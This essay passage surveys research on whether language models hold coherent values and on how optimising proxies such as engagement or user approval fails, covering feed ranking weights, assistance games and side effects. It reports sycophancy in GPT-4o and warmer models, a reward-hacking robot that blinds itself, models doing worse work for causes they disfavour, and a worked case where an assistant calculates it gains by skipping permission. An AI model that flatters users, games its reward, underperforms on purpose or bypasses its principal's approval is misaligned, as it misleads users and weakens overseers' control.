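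A utility function fitted the models' preferences better as the models grew larger. In the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

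Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed this regularity in seven newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they fitted utilities to the models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

### Reading the exchange rates between lives

The most widely repeated result of *Utility Engineering* concerns trade-offs between lives. To calculate them, the researchers varied the number of lives in an outcome and fitted a curve for each country X:

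U(N lives in X) = a · ln(N) + b

Suppose a model's utility for N lives is ln(N) if they are American and ln(N) + 2.3 if they are Japanese. Ten American lives then have a utility of ln(10), or about 2.3, the same as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues report an exchange rate of roughly this size for GPT-4o and describe the model as willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

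That description goes well beyond what the choices show. When two outcomes have equal average utility, the fitted model predicts only that each would win half of the forced choices between them. The prompt asked GPT-4o to choose between the states of the world that two sentences implied, not to decide who would die. News of a life saved may imply different things about the world depending on the country, so GPT-4o's choices don't necessarily show how much it values each person's life.

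Mazeika and colleagues grant that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright. They take its forced choices to reveal a real preference that the denial conceals. But both are answers to prompts, and we would need a further reason to treat one as the model's real view. A charity that used such a model to rank applicants would still have reason to worry about the bias in its choices, whatever the model valued.

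A real preference should also stay roughly the same from one occasion to the next. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five models the same pairwise questions as part of different writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A neutral version gave only the question. The model could reason for a few hundred words before it chose.

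The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and nuclear war stayed near the bottom. Finer comparisons changed much more. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five versions, and for the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none otherwise.

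The figure of 2.47 needs some care because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, and a ratio can vary widely when the underlying utility is close to zero. Two versions typically differed by a factor of 1.55. These ratios also differ from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, which come from the curves for numbers of lives.

A companion experiment on countries compares the effects of changing the task and rewording the question more clearly. Models chose which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture or the longer life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the randomness of the model's answers in 8 of 150, about what chance alone would produce. Tests that only reword a question can therefore make a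 preference look more stable than it will be in use.

None of this involved real conversations, but the tasks resemble ones that people bring to chatbots. One possible explanation is that the model's preferences change with the task. Another is that the model predicts that a Reddit reader and a schoolteacher will want different answers. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to distinguish between these explanations.

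### Improving an option one step at a time

Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence by varying the outcomes. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. The slides for the experiment, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, include a ladder about happiness. On the bottom step a person feels a faint flicker of contentment, on the middle step they are happy for ten minutes, and on the top step they feel happier than ever before and can't help laughing or crying.

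Human reviewers checked the ladders and sent 35 back for revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then had to recover the intended order of the steps. Of the 146 ladders, the researchers kept the 100 that passed every check. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking each question ten times with the step first and ten with the statement first.

If a model would rather have a person be happy than save one alligator, it should also prefer making that person even happier to saving the alligator. So as the option improves, its win rate against a given statement should never fall:

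p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

Suppose a model picks the options on the seven steps 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times out of 20, respectively. The win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, and the curve passes. Now suppose it picks the fifth option only 9 times. That option's win rate is 0.45, lower than the fourth option's 0.50 even though the fourth option is worse, so the curve fails. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

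Across 16 model configurations, the average score was 59.5 per cent. Yet when the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could usually tell which outcome was better, but did not reliably apply that judgement when comparing the outcomes with something else. In the slides' example, GLM-4.5 twice became less likely to choose a person's happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness increased.

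The GPT-5.4 family comes in three sizes, and the researchers tested each with and without a period of reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
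| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

*From Ajayi and colleagues. The trend columns use a statistical test for whether choices follow the order of the steps.*

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one in both settings, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning made all three sizes more coherent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. Other model families gained less from reasoning or got worse, with Opus 4.6 rising from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent and GLM-4.5 falling from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

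The score counts level curves as passing, so a model that never chose any step of a ladder would get full marks for that ladder. Such choices can be coherent, since someone might think that no amount of brief happiness outweighs a life. But a model can also raise its score by responding less to the improvements, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also had unusually flat curves. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell but lowered the share with a significant trend, so some of the gain may come from flatter curves.

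The test can also be too harsh, because a drop of one choice in 20 is enough to fail a curve. If each answer were an independent draw, a model with the same rising probabilities as the passing example would still fail more than half the time by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by setting the models to give their most probable answer, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. They also found that the closest-fitting curve without reversals accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in win rates on average. Most models' preferences roughly followed the ladders, with small reversals.

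Some failures may come from the wording of the ladders. The middle step of the happiness ladder is a bare sentence, while the generated steps around it are longer and more vivid, so a fall between the third and fourth steps could reflect style. The average score was lowest for personal freedom (three ladders) and religion (one ladder) and highest for life and species (four ladders), but these differences are hard to interpret with so few ladders in each category.

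### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. can both be right about their data. Suppose that a model prefers a kayak to a cloud storage account and the storage account to ten dollars. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices and correctly predict that the model will prefer the kayak to ten dollars. They don't predict how it would rank a better kayak, because that wasn't on the list. Utilities can be found for any finite list of outcomes that a model ranks completely and without cycles, so finding them adds little to the ranking itself.

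The Thurstonian model also tolerates some inconsistency. It lets utilities vary at random, so it can treat an odd choice as noise even if the same choice would recur every time. Testing on held-out pairs shows that the choices have a pattern, but the outcomes in those pairs have already appeared in other pairs, and choices based on a price list would pass the same test.

To see how much prediction can hide, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 80 per cent of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest:

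P(choose the ladder option) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

Here t is the step, γ accounts for how hard a particular comparison statement is to beat, and σ converts the total into a probability. A positive β means that better options win more often. The researchers scored the predictions by how often a trial the ladder option won received a higher predicted probability than one it lost. The average was 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the step numbers. Step numbers improved the predictions significantly for about 95 per cent of ladders, even though four in ten curves fell at some point.

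The researchers' most extreme case is GLM-4.5 before post-training. The step number was a useful predictor on 99 per cent of its ladders, but only 10.1 per cent of its curves never fell. The researchers scored this model from its word probabilities rather than from 20 recorded choices. Such probabilities almost never tie, so even a tiny fall counts as a failure. The model's curves were as close to a never-falling curve as the best models' curves were. This weakens the slides' claim that the gap between this model and its post-trained version strongly supports the role-play view, on which post-training selects among many possible characters.

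### Values in surveys and in action

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions from social science, a more conventional way to study values than forced choices between kayaks and asteroids. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten of Schwartz's value dimensions, alongside the answers of about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022.

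Zhang and colleagues describe each model's answers as varying around a stable centre. Most models were further from even the closest national population than any two countries were from each other. About 92 per cent of the gap came from the position of the centre, not from the spread around it. The models also clustered together, and the closed commercial ones did so most tightly. The cluster was near a region of high stimulation, power and self-direction that only about one person in ten occupies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have a narrow, idealised core of values that does not reflect human diversity.

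The clustering is the strongest part of that evidence, because it involves many models from different companies. The small spread within each model is less surprising, because it comes from repeated answers by one system, while a nation's spread comes from differences between people. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than any national population, but one person who took the survey a thousand times would probably vary less than a nation too. The reported spread also differs a good deal between models. It is 0.065 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6.

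Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as the stable preference structure behind its subjective judgements. By that definition, a model has values if its preferences have a stable centre. Holding those values would also require protecting what it rates highly, and the survey cannot show whether a model would do that.

Actions are better evidence of a model's priorities than ratings. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, set in 394 simulated workplaces and other environments. The instructions don't mention the conflict, so the agent reveals a priority only by what it does. Psychologists edited the tasks and scoring guides, and a language model scored all of each agent's actions in a task. The researchers tested 14 models and four harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands.

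The models again resembled each other. Care or loyalty ranked first among the moral values in 11 of the 14 models, and privacy ranked in the bottom two of a list of everyday values in all 14. Some of this agreement may come from the tasks, which language models helped to write, or from using one kind of judge for all the models. For example, if finishing a task usually requires opening people's records, most competent agents will score low on privacy.

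When Dong and colleagues gave four leading models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, the models showed strikingly different priorities in the two formats. This mismatch is the most important result for coherence. Changing the harness, the software around the model, also shifted the agents' priorities, and deliberately written instructions shifted them more. So a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what it will prioritize in a task, and an agent's values depend partly on its harness.

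### How consistent people are

People would not get perfect scores on these tests either. Mazeika and colleagues point out that human judgements also change with framing, which is one reason they record probabilities instead of single answers. People also say one thing in a survey and do another at work. The ladder experiment compares models with a standard of nearly 100 per cent. We can't tell whether 59.5 per cent is unusually low without scores from people tested on the same ladders.

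A perfect score may not be the right ideal. If Chang is right that some options are on a par, then neither a person's happiness nor an alligator's life has to be better than the other, and slightly more happiness may not change that. Someone forced to answer "A" or "B" might pick arbitrarily each time, and could happen to pick the happiness less often as the amount of it rises. Such drops would show that the chooser had no preference. This defence works only for close comparisons, and it makes any exchange rate that researchers calculate from the same choices less meaningful.

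There is a direct comparison with people for one everyday conflict, between honesty and kindness. In an experiment from 2020, people read about someone who had baked a cake, and chose what a person who disliked it would say. Those who wanted to be both informative and kind often chose indirect remarks, such as calling a terrible cake "not amazing". Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave similar stories to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They explained the choices with a formula for the worth of each remark:

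U = w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · appearance

The last term measures how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. On a scale where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind, people projected a balance of 0.49 when asked to be informative and 0.37 when asked to be kind. The same instructions moved the models' weights in the expected directions, but further than they moved people's.

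The models followed an assigned role more completely than people, who seem to bring some of their own balance of values to it. Developers want an assistant to follow instructions, so this is hardly a fault in the product. But if one sentence from a user can reset the weight a model gives to honesty, that weight reflects the instruction more than the model.

### From coherent preferences to held values

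The experiments are strong evidence that language models express regular values. The models' preferences appear coherent in broad comparisons, such as lives against money, but not in fine ones, where a small improvement or a new task can reverse the choice. Holding a value requires more than expressing it regularly and coherently, because the value has to count as a reason when the model is doing something else.

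Zhou and Ackerman tested this directly. After fitting a model's utilities, they asked it to write an essay, a grant summary or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a Chinese text. They told the model it was in a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models that were not shown the promise then judged which piece of work was better.

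If the preferences worked as reasons, the models should have produced better work for the outcome they preferred. Work done for that outcome won 51.2 per cent of 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, with a margin of error that includes 50 per cent. The models were able to do better, since simply asking them to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary prompt. The preferences therefore had no detectable influence on how well a model worked, even though a utility function predicted the same model's choices with 94 per cent accuracy.

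This is the best available evidence against treating the fitted utilities as held values, though it has other explanations. A model may not believe in the sponsor. It may also value doing its job properly, as a surgeon who prefers one patient to another may still operate equally well on both. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and their refusals, so a preference may affect some kinds of behaviour without affecting effort.

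One result is evidence to the contrary. When the prize would fund something harmful that post-training had probably taught the models to reject, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The researchers had removed outright refusals, so the models had agreed to the task and then done it less well. Refusal training might simply have the side effect of making the prose worse. But the result looks more like a held value than any ranking of countries does, because the purpose of the work affected how the models did it.

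## Why optimising a measure fails what the measure stands for

A feed ranker has no values, and people disagree about whether a chatbot has any. How well either serves its users therefore depends largely on its objective, which is usually a proxy. A system can do very well on a proxy and still produce an outcome that neither the user nor the company wanted.

### How a feed scores a post

An engagement-ranked feed gives each post a score of the form

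score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + …

Each P is the model's prediction about one action by this user, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The formula Twitter published in 2023 covered 15 kinds of engagement, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that works through it.

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that, in the first version of the 2023 weights, a like counted half as much as a repost and a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost. Twitter then changed the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

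Consider again the nurse whose feed put a local quarrel above a photograph of her niece. Suppose the model gives her a 10 per cent chance of liking the photograph and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. For a post about the quarrel, it gives her a 2 per cent chance of each. If we count only likes and replies, the revised 2023 weights give

photograph: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077

quarrel: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.28

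The quarrel scores much higher, although she is five times as likely to like the photograph. The formula has one term for replies, so a reply calling a neighbour a liar counts as much as one offering to help him. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* makes the same point about X, where an angry reply still counts as engagement.

X published a new set of weights on 13 August 2026. According to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 5 and copying the link to a post for 20. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). The nurse's two posts would have scored as follows under each set of weights.

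| Weights | Reply weight | Photograph | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2023 version | 27 | 0.104 | 0.55 |
| Revised 2023 version | 13.5 | 0.077 | 0.28 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

*Likes and replies only, with a like weight of 0.5 throughout.*

With these probabilities, the quarrel ranks first at any reply weight above about 2.2. But the current system also adjusts scores in ways that can reverse the order. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August code, describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people the user follows who also follow her. The code also multiplies the score of any post from an account she doesn't follow by 0.75. If the nurse's sister posted the photograph and a stranger posted about the quarrel, the photograph scores 0.09 and the quarrel 0.0825. If the quarrel came from a local newspaper that she follows,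 it keeps its score of 0.11 and ranks first again.

The formula also subtracts points for predicted displeasure. The weight for pressing "not interested" is −43.2, so a 0.2 per cent chance that the nurse would press it cuts the quarrel's score from 0.11 to 0.024. This helps people who press such buttons, but it doesn't protect a user who argues under every post of this kind, regrets it and never presses the button.

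The weights in X's code can't be read as a list of how much X cares about each action. The weight for reporting a post is −234, and some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day. As Antipov relates, each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take that action, and a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

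In the nurse's case, the model's predictions may already be accurate, and improving them would not bring the photograph back to the top. Ranking also concentrates attention at the top of the list, so items with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in how many people see them, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where a quantity that had long tracked the economy could stop doing so once officials used it to guide policy. The usual modern wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

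The proverb is too strong, because optimising a measure can also improve what it stands for. A runner who trains to lower her five-kilometre time usually gets fitter. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) more usefully distinguish four ways a measure can stop tracking what it stands for.

One cause of this failure is selection. Predicted scores contain errors, so a program that picks the highest-scoring post from several thousand will tend to pick one whose error is large and positive. Another is that the measure can stop tracking what it stands for at extremes. Among ordinary posts, the ones people look at for longer may be more interesting, but the one they look at longest may be a video that keeps delaying its point.

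Third, a measure may not cause what it stands for. Close friends may exchange many replies, but a feed that provokes more replies doesn't make friendships closer. Finally, other people may use the measure for their own aims. Once writers learn that replies bring readers, some of them write to provoke replies. De Pasquale and colleagues describe people who make content for feeds shifting towards topics and formats known to get high engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational ones.

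Goodhart's law gives no indication of when a measure will fail or how badly. For that we need a model with explicit assumptions.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and would like more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase for ever. The person can act only through a machine, whose objective includes only some of the attributes. The machine changes the world step by step and eventually raises its objective as high as the resource limit allows.

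Their first theorem is that if a machine settles into a final state, every attribute its objective left out will have fallen to its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could score better by shifting resources from it to an attribute in the objective. The machine does this to free up resources, not out of hostility towards the omitted attribute.

A small example shows what this does to the person. Suppose there are ten units of attention to divide between something measured, m, and something unmeasured, w. The true value of a division is

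V = √m + √w, where m + w = 10

The square roots mean that the more there is of either thing, the less another unit of it adds. The machine sees only m.

| m | w | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine does good at first by pursuing its incomplete objective. At m = 2, the measured thing is scarce, and moving a unit to it adds about twice as much value as it takes away. By m = 5, the value added and the value lost are equal, and after that each further unit takes away more than it adds. By m = 8, the whole gain is gone. The machine's score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress.

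In this example the damage is limited because w cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, it assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under that assumption, fully optimising any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute will reduce true value to or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

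The proof extends the reasoning of the first theorem. The assumption guarantees that, among all possible states worth at least some level u to the person, one scores highest on the machine's objective. From that state, the machine can still trade some of the omitted attribute for more of a measured one. This raises its score above that of every state worth at least u, so the states it prefers must be worth less than u. The converse also holds. Where the assumption fails, there is some incomplete objective that a machine could optimise to the limit without such a loss.

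Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, the diversity of posts and the wellbeing of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Value is highest, at 20, when each of the four is 5. If the objective covers only revenue and quality, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rose and then fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective included.

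How far the theorem applies to a real feed depends on its assumptions. It assumes that the attributes compete, but removing duplicate posts and spam, which waste attention, could improve engagement and wellbeing together. It also describes what eventually happens when a fixed objective is optimised without limit, so it cannot be used to determine whether any existing feed is past the point where more engagement does harm. Finally, the model assumes that people truly want more of whatever the objective mentions, whereas an angry reply may be worth nothing to anybody. The theorem describes the harm from leaving things out, and a designer who also measures the wrong things can do worse.

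### When people do what they don't want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that it is a mistake to assume that what people freely choose to do with their time reveals what they prefer. The assumption sounds reasonable and gives platforms a reason to rely on engagement, but the paper argues that it would cause trouble even for a platform that wanted only its users' happiness. It compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

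In this model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each post has a probability p of tempting the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets value v̄ from an average post while its interest lasts, and its interest continues after each post with probability q. With every post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

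A visit therefore has two parts. The user's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of these brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. Then, though she has had enough, she goes on until a post fails to tempt her. This takes p/(1 − p) more posts on average, and each costs her W. So

average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second number would be negative, she stays away. In the table below, a post is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and her time is worth 1 per post.

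| Change to the feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts that hold her interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting posts | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more tempting posts | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

*Calculated from the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues.*

The second and third rows have the same average visit length, but the user gets four times as much out of the visits in one as in the other. A company that compares the two changes by average visit length will rate them equally, and will rate the last row best of all. If the posts become even slightly more tempting than in the last row, the user deletes the app, so the company sees engagement rise for months and then suddenly loses the user.

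Temptation can benefit her in this model if more tempting posts are also more enjoyable, so that a post is worth 2 + p. With q still at 0.8, her benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55, and visits lengthen from 5 posts to about 6.2. Up to this point, engagement is a good guide to her benefit. Beyond it, visits keep getting longer while her benefit falls, reaching zero when engagement peaks at about 14.5 posts per visit.

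Whether a user returns is better evidence of benefit than how long she stays, because her reflective self decides whether to return. But she keeps returning as long as she gets any benefit, so her return shows only that visits are worth something to her. Long-term results are also hard to train on. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers have tried to optimise for satisfaction and for whether users stay with a platform, but the data are sparse and arrive late.

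The weakest part of the model is its assumption that the reflective self is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. But a man who thinks he ought to be reading about pensions may be better off with an hour of comic videos, and some regret is only habit or guilt. The argument against relying on engagement still holds, because if either self can be wrong, a count of posts viewed can't show which of them was right on a given evening.

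### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots face a version of the same problem, although their developers often ask people for a judgement instead of counting clicks. If users like the man who wants to resign after a row with his manager give a thumbs-up more often to a chatbot that tells them they are right than to one that suggests waiting a day, training on those ratings will favour flattery. They rate the reply when they are angriest, and the ratings don't record what they think a month later.

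In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway.

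This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because several things changed at once. Other research makes the diagnosis plausible. Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined a public set of human comparisons between answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then tested the effects of flattery in controlled experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers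 as better and were more willing to use the model again.

In the terms of the ten-unit example, approval is m, and the friendship the user might have repaired is part of w. The participants sincerely judged the flattering answers to be better, so asking people for their opinion doesn't solve the problem if they answer before they know how the advice turned out.

Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to answer more warmly and found that the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting false claims. The warmer models were also more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed these problems.

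Warmth and approval still have value. People often approve of an answer because it helped them, and a model that nobody liked wouldn't help anyone. As with the ten units, the first steps towards approval are probably worth taking, but it is hard to know when to stop.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues gave a mathematical form to Russell's remedy of leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is also known as the assistance game. A person and a machine play together and receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible preferences, then revises the probabilities as it watches what the person does.

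Suppose an assistant with access to the man's email has drafted his resignation. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that sending the letter would be worth +10 to him and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Sending it at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the assistant asks first, and the man approves the letter only when it would be good for him, the expected worth is

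0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So a machine that cares only about the man's payoff has a reason to ask him, and for the same reason it would let him switch it off. This improves on a fixed objective because nobody had to add a rule about asking permission.

The assistant's reason to ask depends on its own uncertainty and on the man's judgement. If it were certain that he wanted the letter sent, it would expect to gain nothing by asking, even if it were mistaken. If the man gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e points. When e is above 0.4, that is less than the 2 points the assistant expects from sending the letter without asking, so by its own estimate it does better not to ask. A man who has just stormed out of his manager's office may well be wrong that often.

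A more general objection is that behaviour alone doesn't show what someone values. To infer what people want from what they do, a machine needs an account of how wants lead to actions, including how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any pattern of behaviour fits many such accounts. The same choices could come from a person who pursues his preferences perfectly or from one who has the opposite preferences and always acts against them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the right one.

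The model of the two selves gives a less extreme example. Swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. Suppose an interesting post is worth 4 to a user and her time is again worth 1 per post. If q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, she enjoys five posts on average and then views one too many, for a benefit of 14. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, she enjoys two and views four too many, for a benefit of 2. Even a complete record of her session lengths would not be enough for a machine to distinguish these two cases.

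In such a case, a well-designed machine in an assistance game would stay uncertain and look for better evidence, which is the main advantage of this approach over a feed that simply maximises session length. But the machine would stay uncertain only if its designers had included temptation among the possible explanations for long visits. The standard formula for inferring preferences assumes that people usually pick what is best for them. A machine using it would treat long visits as evidence of enjoyment, becoming more confident with each one until it had no reason to seek better evidence. The designers' assumptions about human error would then cause the same harm as a fixed objective.

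Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of data from outside the feed could help a platform learn which of its content is merely tempting. For example, the platform could ask a few users the next day whether they were glad they had spent time there. According to JOPR, X's published code already has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could use such evidence without writing a complete objective. At regular intervals, a person reviews the state of the world and gives the machine a new objective, made up of the attributes that then matter most relative to the resources they use. In the ten-unit example, the person would reward m while it is below 5 and switch to w if m goes past 5. They prove that each step improves the outcome, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world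 much between reviews. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. The assumption about limited change between reviews recalls Wiener's warning about machines that finish acting before anyone can intervene.

The method still requires the person to know roughly how the unmeasured things are doing, and the company chose a proxy because it didn't know. But the person needs this knowledge only at each review, and only well enough to tell which attributes have become scarce, which is much easier than putting a number on wellbeing for every post. Companies can also revise an objective, as the weight on replies has already fallen from 27 to 13.5 to 5. Lowering the weight begins to correct the objective if engineers do it because users who spent the evening arguing regretted it the next morning, but not if they do it because a trial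 showed that people then stay longer, since that is still optimising engagement.

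## What counts as a side effect, and how one can be penalised

Reviewing an objective periodically helps only if somebody notices what the system has damaged in the meantime. It would be better if the system caused less disruption to begin with, even to things nobody had thought to protect. Research on side effects looks for ways to build such systems.

### Side effects and other kinds of harm

A side effect is an effect on something the objective leaves out, and is neither the aim nor needed to achieve it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette. The broken eggs are not a side effect, because an omelette can't be made without breaking them. The smell of frying in the flat upstairs is a side effect, even if no cook could prevent it, because it isn't needed to make the omelette. Some side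 effects may be welcome, such as a smell the neighbour enjoys, but researchers mostly study those that people would rather avoid.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces, continued its cleaning cycle and smeared them around the house. The paper distinguishes such side effects from system failures and deliberate attacks. It also points out that these side effects can happen even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the designers' knowledge of the world is incomplete.

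In the nurse's town, an engagement-ranked feed could be involved in several kinds of harm.

| What happens | Kind of harm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Users spend evenings on posts they later regret reading | Wrong proxy | Engagement was meant to stand for what users find worthwhile |
| Shopkeepers who never use the app lose trade because of quarrels on it | Side effect | Their trade is outside the objective, and losing it does nothing for engagement |
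| A man uses the app to spread a lie about his former wife | Misuse | A user intends the harm |
| A bug shows everyone the same post forty times | Malfunction | The system departs from its design |
| The company learns about the shopkeepers and keeps the feed as it is | Cost knowingly accepted | Somebody weighed the harm and went ahead |

Whether a harm is a side effect or the result of a wrong proxy depends on what the company meant engagement to stand for. If the company meant it to stand for everything the app does for the town, the lost trade is also a failure of the proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes side effects as one way of getting an objective wrong. Another way is reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.

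Causing some damage can be reasonable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that it is acceptable for a robot to knock over a vase to save somebody's life, but not to knock over an inhabited building.

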